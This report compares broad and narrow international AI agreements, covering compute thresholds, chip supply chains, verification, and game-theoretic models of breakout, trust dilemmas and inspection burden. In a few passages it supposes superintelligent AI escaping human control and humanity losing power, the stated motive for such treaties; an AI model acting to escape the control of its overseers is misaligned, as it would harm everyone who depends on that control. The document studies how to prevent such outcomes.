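# Broad versus narrow international agreements on AI compute and safety

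## What is being compared when an AI agreement is called broad or narrow?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept duties about how they and the companies under their jurisdiction build, sell or use AI systems. Researchers have drafted several such agreements to hold back the most capable systems, out of concern that these could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. A broad agreement could cover many activities, from training models to using them in weapons, while a narrow one could cover a single activity that outsiders can observe and have inspectors monitor it. People often frame the choice as "broad but weak" against "narrow but strong", and the practical question is which gives a government better reason to comply.

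### Compute and why agreements aim at it

Proposals to limit advanced AI largely rely on controlling hardware, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight of them. The usual term for what they would control is compute, which covers the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips and data centres that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Developers use compute first to train a model, by adjusting its internal values against huge quantities of text, images or other data, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Training, inference and safety research all draw on the same stock of chips, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats compute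 that a laboratory gives to one as lost to the others.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, has needed so much compute because larger models have generally performed better. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to train neural networks, the layered mathematical structures behind most current AI, on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images. The networks could then grow far larger, and their general performance rose predictably as developers used more computation. However, Sastry and colleagues point to specialised systems that do impressive things in one field with much less compute, and they think governments will probably need other tools for small but dangerous models, such as some military ones.

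Governments can control chips more easily than code, datasets or trained models, because anyone who has one of those can share a copy and keep the original, while a chip can be in only one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues add that large AI projects are easy to detect, since they use thousands of specialized chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. They also say that suppliers can refuse to sell chips and that inspectors can count them and measure their speed. Very few firms make the hardware. The Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that because there are so few plants, states could monitor production or, in the worst case, halt it.

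Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect hardware to stay relevant whatever methods developers adopt, because AI has to run on physical machines. But better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a determined state could spread one forbidden training run over many modest-sized sites.

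Rules about compute usually measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Engineers give the size of a training run as total FLOP and the speed of the hardware as FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. A thousand of the same chips would take a little over three years. A limit on total FLOP would treat the two runs alike, while a limit on cluster speed could cover only the larger cluster.

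Either kind of limit uses a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, as a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart would ideally restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They use training compute instead because the science of AI safety is too immature to support such a rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that a cap on training compute would not pause AI progress by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that stay under the cap.

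### Four properties behind two words

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues against ranking institutions on a single scale from weaker to stronger, because such a scale combines several separate features. The terms "broad" and "narrow" have the same problem, and a few hypothetical clauses are enough to distinguish the properties they combine.

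An agreement's scope is the number of kinds of conduct it regulates, and "broad" and "narrow", without qualification, mean large and small scope. A treaty whose only operative clause is "No party shall allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" has the smallest possible scope. Adding "No party shall launch a weapon on the decision of an AI system alone" doubles it. Koremenos and colleagues contrast the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules cover most trade issues, with a 1965 deal between the United States and Canada about cars. They acknowledge that the counting is partly a matter of judgement, since nobody has settled whether all traded goods make up one issue or several. AI agreements raise the same difficulty. A duty to report chip purchases might look like an extra obligation on top of the training cap, but if the reports serve only to show that nobody is breaking the cap, the duty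 limits no further conduct, and it is more useful to count it as enforcement.

The clause "This treaty enters into force once the United States and China have ratified it" concerns membership, the number of states that join, and does not change the list of forbidden acts. Much of the scholarship on treaties uses "broader" to mean having more members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses it this way when he disputes the common belief that a broader agreement must be a shallower one. Applying his finding to the number of obligations in an AI agreement would be a mistake. The agreement that Finke works through, in which the NATO states and China accept one main limit on training compute, has a sizeable membership but a narrow scope.

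Suppose next that the number in the training clause rises from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP. Scope and membership stay the same, but if nobody intends a run that large, the clause no longer requires anyone to change their plans. The treaty has lost depth, which *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) treats as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because nobody observes the world without the treaty. The paper suggests estimating that world from conditions at the time of signing, or by extending the earlier trend.

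The choice between those substitutes matters a good deal for compute. Gan assumes in a model that installed compute doubles every six months. If the largest training runs grew at that pace, a cap at sixteen times the size of today's largest run would constrain nobody at signing but would start to bind two years later. Such a cap has no depth when judged by conditions at signing, but it grows deeper for as long as it lasts when judged by the trend.

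The last invented clause reads: "Inspectors may enter any declared data centre at a day's notice, and a party in breach loses its supply of chips from the others." It provides enforcement, which consists of verification (checking whether parties keep their obligations) and consequences for detected violations. Either can exist without the other, since governments may do nothing about what inspectors report, or may threaten penalties for acts they cannot detect.

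Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes whether an agreement is legally binding from what it requires and how the parties monitor it. Countries implement the Basel Accord, which covers the capital that banks must hold, even though it is not legally binding, while some agreements set up no system of review. Enforcement also does not require a central authority with its own powers. WTO panels rule on whether a member has broken the rules, but the injured member carries out any retaliation, within set limits.

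### Two changes at once

Suppose that someone compares a broad, weakly enforced agreement with a narrow, strongly enforced one and finds that states keep the narrow one more faithfully. Write K for the share of obligations that states keep. The gap between the two agreements then splits into two parts:

K(narrow, strong) − K(broad, weak) = [K(narrow, strong) − K(narrow, weak)] + [K(narrow, weak) − K(broad, weak)]

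Two effects make up the difference in compliance between a narrow, strongly enforced agreement and a broad, weakly enforced one. The first is the effect of strengthening enforcement of a narrow agreement, and the second is the effect of narrowing a weakly enforced one. As an invented example, states might keep 90 per cent of their obligations in the narrow, strong case and 50 per cent in the broad, weak one. If they would have kept 55 per cent under a narrow, weak agreement, scope explains five points of the forty-point gap and enforcement explains thirty-five. If they would have kept 85 per cent, scope explains thirty-five points and enforcement explains five. Comparing only the narrow, strong case with the broad, weak one cannot show which split is correct. A full account would also need the broad, strong case, because inspection might raise compliance more or less under a broad agreement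 than under a narrow one.

Real agreements occupy all four positions.

| | Weakly enforced | Strongly enforced |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad scope** | Helsinki Final Act (1975): pledges on security, economic cooperation and human rights, without legal force | WTO agreements: rules on most trade issues, with panels that judge disputes and authorise retaliation |
| **Narrow scope** | US–China understanding (November 2026): humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987): a ban on one class of missiles, with on-site inspection |

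The Chemical Weapons Convention is a broad, strongly enforced security treaty that bans a whole category of weapons, from development to use, and sends inspectors to check compliance. The American–Chinese understanding on human control of military AI is narrow, and it is weakly enforced because no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

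"Strongly" is a matter of degree. The INF Treaty let each side send inspectors into the other's territory, but the main response to a violation was to withdraw. The four examples also differ in membership and depth, so they show that the combinations are possible but not which works best.

Scope and enforcement may also be connected. A short list of duties could be easier to inspect and expose fewer secrets, so narrowness would help deter cheating by making strong enforcement more practical. It is equally possible that states accept inspectors only where they already badly want a deal, in which case cutting a broad treaty down to one clause would not make them accept inspectors. Depth, or how much a treaty asks states to change, also complicates the comparison. Downs and colleagues argue that states tend to sign treaties that ask for only modest changes, so cheating gains them little and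 a small amount of enforcement is enough. An excellent compliance record under weak enforcement may therefore show only that the treaty is shallow.

### What an agreement is for

States also make agreements for reasons that have little to do with preventing violations. Harack and colleagues divide possible AI agreements into five families: sharing knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common project, preparing for emergencies, and regulating development and use. Only regulation is mainly about limits. An agreement can also serve to share information or establish a norm. The United States and China, for example, agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On norms, legal scholars whom Raustiala cites hold that even non-binding pledges can contribute over time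 to customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states do and accept as obligatory.

This report compares broad and narrow agreements by whether they achieve deterrence, meaning that a party expects to do no better by defecting (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it) than by complying. Deterrence is the right standard for a limit on training, where one state's secret violation could greatly harm the others, but not for a hotline, which can work perfectly without deterring anyone. Norms and information still matter when they affect whether a party expects to gain by defecting. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply with an agreement that has no enforcement mechanism, and a state loses reputation only if others share an idea of what it should have done and learn that it didn't do it.

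### The evidence available

No binding agreement limits AI development or compute and uses inspectors to check compliance. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it contains no obligations aimed at general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots. More demanding schemes exist as drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and would verify each other's compliance. Nobody has tried such a scheme, so any judgement about whether it would hold relies on indirect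 evidence.

Formal models, such as Gan's game between a leading and a following country, are one source. In one worked example, Gan calculates that voluntary cooperation remains supportable for 18.9 months into a pause. This figure depends on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative calibration, and Gan describes the baseline numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Halving the assumed cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. A model like this can show which quantities matter and the direction of their effects, but not when voluntary cooperation would actually stop being supportable.

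Other treaties show how governments have actually behaved, but they cover different subjects. Finke compares AI limits with nuclear and biological arms treaties because of the scale of the possible harm, and with environmental treaties because restraint means giving up economic gains. An AI limit would involve both, and none of these precedents combines them in the same way. Statistical studies of many treaties can average out the peculiarities of single cases, but they still have the problem that Downs and colleagues identified, because states choose which treaties to sign and how strictly to police them.

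Engineering studies deal with AI directly. Scher and Thiergart examine how one state could locate another's chips, confirm that known data centres are not carrying out a large training run, and check that tests of a model are genuine. They judge that verification is probably feasible given substantial political will, although most of the methods they describe need years of research first. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Such studies can estimate the chance that an inspector would find a hidden cluster of chips, but the best evidence on whether any government would then act on the finding still comes from models and older treaties.

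## When does breaking an agreement not pay?

Suppose a state has agreed with a rival to stop training more powerful AI systems, but is considering continuing in secret. It will weigh what it could gain, how likely the rival is to find out in time to react, and how much worse off that reaction would leave it. The number of obligations in the agreement matters only if it changes one of these.

### Four payoffs and one condition

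Gan describes the choice with four payoffs, each a number for how good an outcome is for one state, all things considered:

- C, mutual restraint: both states keep to the pause.
- T, unanswered breakout: the state advances in secret and the other does not respond.
- R, open race: both states advance.
- S, waiting: the state stays paused while its rival advances.

Gan assumes that T is the largest payoff, followed by C, R and S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, because T is larger than C and R is larger than S. Both therefore advance and get R, although both would prefer C.

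Monitoring makes a breakout a gamble. Let q be the chance that the other state detects the breakout in time, and suppose that it then restarts its own programme. The two states are now in an open race, so the cheat gets R. If the other state does not find out in time, the cheat gets T. On average, cheating pays qR + (1 − q)T, while complying pays C. The state has no reason to cheat as long as

C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T,

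which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is how much a successful breakout adds to the payoff from complying, and the denominator is how much a cheat loses if detected in time. The required chance of detection rises when a breakout becomes more valuable, and falls when mutual restraint becomes more valuable or an open race becomes worse.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an agreement as more stable when defecting first adds less to the defector's chance of winning the race (a lower T) and when the agreement does more to reduce the risk of catastrophe (a higher C). It concludes that verification would probably add stability by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

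### Gan's example at the start of a pause

In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each state and control over the strategic outcome is worth 4, which the two states split equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
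|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Open race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, the condition requires a detection chance of at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. The example shows that deterrence can work even when detection is far from certain. The 32 per cent is not a target for real inspectors, though, because these payoffs, like the model's other numbers, are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

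The required chance also depends on the response bringing the cheat back to an even race, where its payoff is 1.0. If the cheat kept enough of its lead for a payoff of 1.8, the required chance would rise to 50 per cent. If penalties cut its payoff to 0, 22 per cent would be enough.

To stop a breakout, others must detect it and respond before it succeeds. The time they have to do this is the response window, which Gan sets at 12 months at the start of the pause. The window is longer than the weaker state's initial six-month lag because that state has been advancing largely by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it catches up. The window gets shorter as the pause goes on and the stock of chips grows.

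For an agreement to hold, monitoring must be good enough to deter violations, responding to a violation must be worthwhile, and the benefits of cooperation must outweigh the burden of monitoring.

To model deterrence, Gan treats discoveries of a secret programme as random events that occur on average m times a month. The chance of at least one discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32 per cent in 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, a secret programme would take 31 months on average to discover.

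Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 units for every unit of m, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by C − R = 1.5. A state will therefore refuse any agreement that needs more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Between 0.0319 and 0.0556, monitoring is enough to deter violations, and each state still does better by signing than by racing. At 0.0319, monitoring lowers each state's payoff by about 0.86, leaving it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

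This range can easily disappear. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither state would pay for more than 0.0278 findings a month, which is too few to deter cheating. A response window shorter than 6.9 months would also rule out an agreement, because the necessary monitoring would cost more than 1.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months.

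Both states also have to pass the tests, so the agreement needs enough monitoring to deter the one more tempted to break it. If the leader expected to win 60 per cent of the control in an open race, the follower would expect only 40 per cent and would gain less from a pause that preserved this balance. The required chance of detecting a violation by the follower would then rise from 32 to 43 per cent.

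The remaining question is whether the deceived state would respond. By the time it learns of the breakout, it has already paid for monitoring, so that expense doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting. In the example, racing gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so it restarts development. The control it recovers is worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, which exceeds the 0.8 it loses to development spending and added danger.

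A race can be too dangerous for this threat to work. With the other values unchanged, R falls below S once the chance of catastrophe in an open race exceeds about 53 per cent. The deceived state would then rather fall behind than race, and a rival that understood this would not fear detection. This happens in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart is not credible at that point, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Greater fear of racing makes both states want an agreement more, but it can also remove the threat that deters them from breaking it.

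### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the minimum monitoring rate, a state that attempts a breakout still succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. However, it gains only 0.7 over complying if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is detected in time. The expected gain and loss are therefore about equal, so on average the state does no better than if it had complied.

Deterrence therefore works only on a government that sees its payoffs roughly as the treaty's designers did. Suppose the designers put a government's payoff from a breakout at 3.2, but its leaders put it at 4.0. Deterring them would take a 50 per cent chance of detection, so monitoring designed for 32 per cent would not be enough, and their breakout would probably succeed. Gan also assumes that governments care only about average results. A government willing to take a bad bet for a chance at dominance would need more deterrence,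 and one that dreaded being caught would need less.

Preventing a breakout takes much more monitoring than deterring one. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout down to 10 per cent over 12 months would take 0.192 findings a month, six times the minimum for deterrence and more than three times what either state would pay for. The most monitoring they would accept leaves the chance at 51 per cent. The states in this example would pay for 90 per cent protection only if the cost per unit fell from 27 to below 8. Negotiators who call an agreement "verifiable" may mean that it deters breakouts or that it prevents them, and the difference matters a great deal if a single successful breakout could be irreversible.

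Two states could keep an agreement that passes all three tests, but they won't necessarily do so. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. A state that expects its rival to cheat gets R for certain by racing. If it pauses, it gets R only if it discovers the cheating in time, and otherwise it gets S, which is worse.

With Gan's payoffs and the minimum monitoring rate, complying is as good as cheating only if a state is completely sure that its rival is complying, and any doubt makes cheating the better choice. At 0.04 findings a month, the state needs to be about 64 per cent sure, and at the maximum of 0.0556, about 36 per cent. Monitoring above the minimum therefore lets states cooperate despite some doubt about each other, although at the maximum it uses up everything they gain by cooperating. Gan also assumes that findings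 are always true and public, and accepts that false alarms or private intelligence could make cooperation harder.

### The trust dilemma

In Gan's example, monitoring turns a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where each state wants to do whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence puts states in that position from the start. They call it a trust dilemma. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

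People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three dangers from them. First, if a project could break a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the project before completion or steal its results. Second, losing control of a system able to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic, and the sudden leap in ability that such an advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming power at home, which could end democracy in the state that won.

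If these dangers are large enough, a state is better off under mutual restraint than as the only one racing, so C is larger than T. It would still rather race than wait if its rival were racing, so R is larger than S. Neither state has any reason to cheat on a partner that it trusts. The remaining problem is doubt. If r is the chance that the rival is complying, restraint is the better choice when

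r ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

Katzke and Futerman give example payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the rival races. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument works only with the order given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

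In a trust dilemma, cheating on a compliant partner is already unattractive, so an agreement has less need of punishment than of verification, which gives each side the information it lacks about the other. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation, and that its main purpose might be to establish an initial trust that would grow as both sides kept the agreement. They doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement, such as a commitment to bomb illegal data centres, because the shared danger of a race might be enough.

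How much imperfection is tolerable depends on the payoffs, though, and the 11 per cent comes from a very large gap between mutual restraint and racing alone. Less is tolerable in another example from the same paper, where the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if verification made it more than 90 per cent sure that China was doing the same. The example leaves out war and the concentration of power at home, which would make holding back more attractive, but it shows that a government can fear superintelligence and still need very good evidence of its rival's restraint.

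The argument also assumes that governments see the danger clearly and know that their rivals do too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, but they give enforcement a larger role. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most capable people at all mental work.) They think that if cheating is more tempting than they have suggested, verification and enforcement both become central, and enforcement would have to be very strong.

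### Which beliefs decide between the two games

The order of the four payoffs determines which game the states are in. Besides the orders that produce the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, three others matter for an agreement.

| Order of payoffs | Usual name | What would keep a pause in place |
|---|---|---|
| T > R > C > S | Deadlock | Nothing, since both states prefer a race |
| T > C > R > S | Prisoner's dilemma | Timely detection and a response |
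| T > C > S > R | Chicken | A response other than restarting the race |
| C > T and R > S | Trust dilemma | Confidence that the other side is complying |
| C > T and S > R | Harmony | Each state's own interest |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is larger than C, and a trust dilemma if C is larger than T. Which one the states face depends mostly on how dangerous they believe it would be for one state to push ahead alone, compared with both pausing. In Gan's example, raising the danger of a lone breakout lowers T, while raising the danger of an open race lowers only R and so does not affect the comparison. If a lone breakout has more than a 34 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of the 20 per cent that Gan assumes, T falls below C and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Even then, each state would have to be about 85 per cent sure that the other was complying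 if the chance of catastrophe were 36 per cent, and 67 per cent sure if it were 40 per cent.

Whether breaking an agreement is worthwhile also depends on how a state values each outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs assumed by people who favour racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other state races. They lower the mutual race to 1 because racing adds to several risks, including nuclear war and loss of control. They then lower racing alone to 3, no better than mutual restraint, because a small lead may not allow a state to dominate its rivals, who could also steal the model or sabotage the project. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation could reduce the remaining risks, and the result is a trust dilemma.

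With these numbers, deterring a violation requires a detection chance of 50 per cent at the start, 33 per cent after the first change and zero after the second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their payoffs beyond the order, so the fall in the required chance is more informative than the exact percentages. A supporter of racing would dispute the last two steps, because they depend on a lead being worth less, and cooperation more, than that person believes.

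*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach it receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added risk of catastrophe. If both are equally cautious, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, so the accelerating country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma if c is larger.

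Suppose, as an invented example, that coming first is worth 10 to a country, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.25. Accelerating alone then gains it 2. If it puts the expected shared harm from a catastrophe at 1, it will accelerate whatever its rival does. If it puts that harm at 3, it will hold back as long as it expects its rival to. Three beliefs can therefore change the game: how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be, how much better it is to come first than second, and how much speed improves the odds of coming first.

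Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however large c is. Both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so holding back against an accelerating rival avoids none of it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses makes the world somewhat safer even when its rival does not. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

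For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win, the formulas give racing as the only stable outcome if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. If the loser of a safe race kept 30 per cent of the prize, these boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win also lowers them, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

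Agreement is harder when one state leads the other. On the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, a state with a lead of 0.2 would pause even against a racing rival once the harm from losing control passed about 1.4. The trailing state would keep racing until the harm passed about 3.6, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. Between those values, an agreement would have to deter only the trailing state, but the leader could not credibly threaten to race in return.

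At the other extreme, a state may see too little danger to want an agreement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always develop unsafely earn 68 each before accounting for risk, while two who always develop safely earn 59 each. Both do better by developing safely only when the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that, the players are in a deadlock, meaning both prefer mutual unsafe development, so there is no mutually beneficial safety agreement for verification or punishment to protect.

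The prospect of future losses can also deter cheating, but it deters less as governments come to believe that AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues consider a version of the game in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and a country that accelerates once faces an accelerating rival from then on. Repetition can support cooperation when cautious development also brings greater benefits in the rounds before AGI, because a country that cheats gives up those benefits. If there is a 90 per cent chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, the countries can expect nine more rounds of benefits. If the chance is 50 per cent, they can expect only one.

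Experts disagree on most of these points. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort their views into doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI can easily neutralise its opponents' defences. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose power. T is very large for an actor that believes only the first doctrine and very small for one that believes only the second. Katzke and Futerman's argument combines the military advantage of the first with a serious risk of the second, and it holds only if the risk outweighs the advantage.

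Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks. This is better evidence about public opinion and official statements than about how leaders would weigh a secret advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

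The two governments may also hold different beliefs, a possibility Abraham and colleagues leave out of their model. If one sees a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is enough to keep the first in the agreement but not the second. And if the second cheats, the first does better by racing than by waiting. The monitoring and the response therefore have to be strong enough to deter whichever government is less afraid of superintelligence.

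## Does adding obligations strengthen or weaken deterrence?

Suppose two states have agreed to pause the training of more capable AI systems, and their negotiators propose a second obligation without adding members. Inspectors would have more to check, and each government would have another rule it may want to break. But each government would also have more to lose if the agreement collapsed, and the new rule may close a way around the pause.

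### Inspectors with more to watch

In the example from Gan in the previous section, deterring a breakout takes at least 0.0319 findings a month, and neither state will pay for more than 0.0556. Suppose, as an invented extension, that the second obligation is equally tempting to break, so it also needs a 32 per cent chance of detection within 12 months, and that checking it takes separate inspections. Together, the two obligations need 0.0638 findings a month, more than either state will pay for, so an agreement that would have held with one obligation fails with two. If the states paid for the maximum and split it evenly, a breach of either obligation would have only a 28 per cent chance of detection within 12 months.

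The states will pay for more monitoring if the second obligation makes cooperation more valuable. Monitoring at 0.0638 findings a month would cost each state 1.72, while the pause alone is worth 1.5, so the second obligation has to add at least 0.22. A minor clause might add only 0.15, and a state might gain 0.07 by breaking it unnoticed, compared with 0.7 for a breakout. Deterring a breach of the clause would still take a 32 per cent chance of detection, because the gain from cheating has shrunk in proportion to the loss from being caught. With the clause, the states would pay for up to 0.0611 findings a month, still short of 0.0638.

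A clause that few governments would want to break is much easier to police. If a 5 per cent chance of detection were enough to deter a breach, the clause would add only about 0.004 findings a month, and the agreement's total burden would stay well below the most the states would accept.

The mathematical literature on inspection games explains why inspectors can't save effort by ignoring a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) models an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation, and it assumes that the party plans any violation strategically. Such a party would break the rule that nobody watches. An early version by Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises, gives the inspector fewer visits than there are periods to cover. The inspected party can count the visits, so it knows when few are left.

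*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) analyzes how an inspector with fixed staff, equipment and time should divide them among several independent parties, and how much inspection effort is needed to deter every violation. Its motivating example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A later model, reviewed in *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019), divides the effort among countries and then among the facilities inside each one. Under an agreement with several obligations, an inspector must also divide effort among those obligations within a single country.

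One visit can sometimes check two obligations, whereas the dilution argument assumes that each needs its own inspections. Gan models a case where both states also commit to the same amount of safety research during the pause. In the simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout falls from 0.0319 to 0.0267 findings a month, and the most that states would pay for rises from 0.0556 to 0.0591. If checking the research costs nothing extra, cooperation remains supportable until month 25.5 of the pause instead of month 18.9. Any extra cost brings that date forward, and a 27 per cent rise in the unit cost of monitoring would cancel the whole gain. However, states in this game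 can only pause or advance. They cannot keep the pause while neglecting the safety research, so the calculation leaves out the temptation to do so.

### What else inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the expense of inspection usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They think the real obstacle is what inspectors learn by accident. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack it.

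Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be open enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the deal (the security requirement). A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

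The model covers a single kind of arming, but it suggests what a new obligation would do. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the restricted activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or easily mistaken for a permitted one, and more dangerous when the same sites hold other secrets. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, requires inspecting a few large reactors and processing plants. A ban on turning the material into weapons requires inspecting many military bases, where the work can pass for testing of ordinary explosives. A government would find an agreement with both bans much harder to accept than one with only the first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reflects this difference. It provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

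In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their largest warships but failed to agree on armies and air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Iraq's government had more to fear from inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that concealed its weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal safety, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996.

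These cases fit the theory, although Coe and Vaynman selected them and did not test the theory on a sample of all negotiations. The talks that led to the INF Treaty also show that a government's estimate of the danger can change. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept them itself. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition after concluding that their own military had resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Better inspection methods can therefore allow an agreement to include an obligation that it would otherwise have to leave out.

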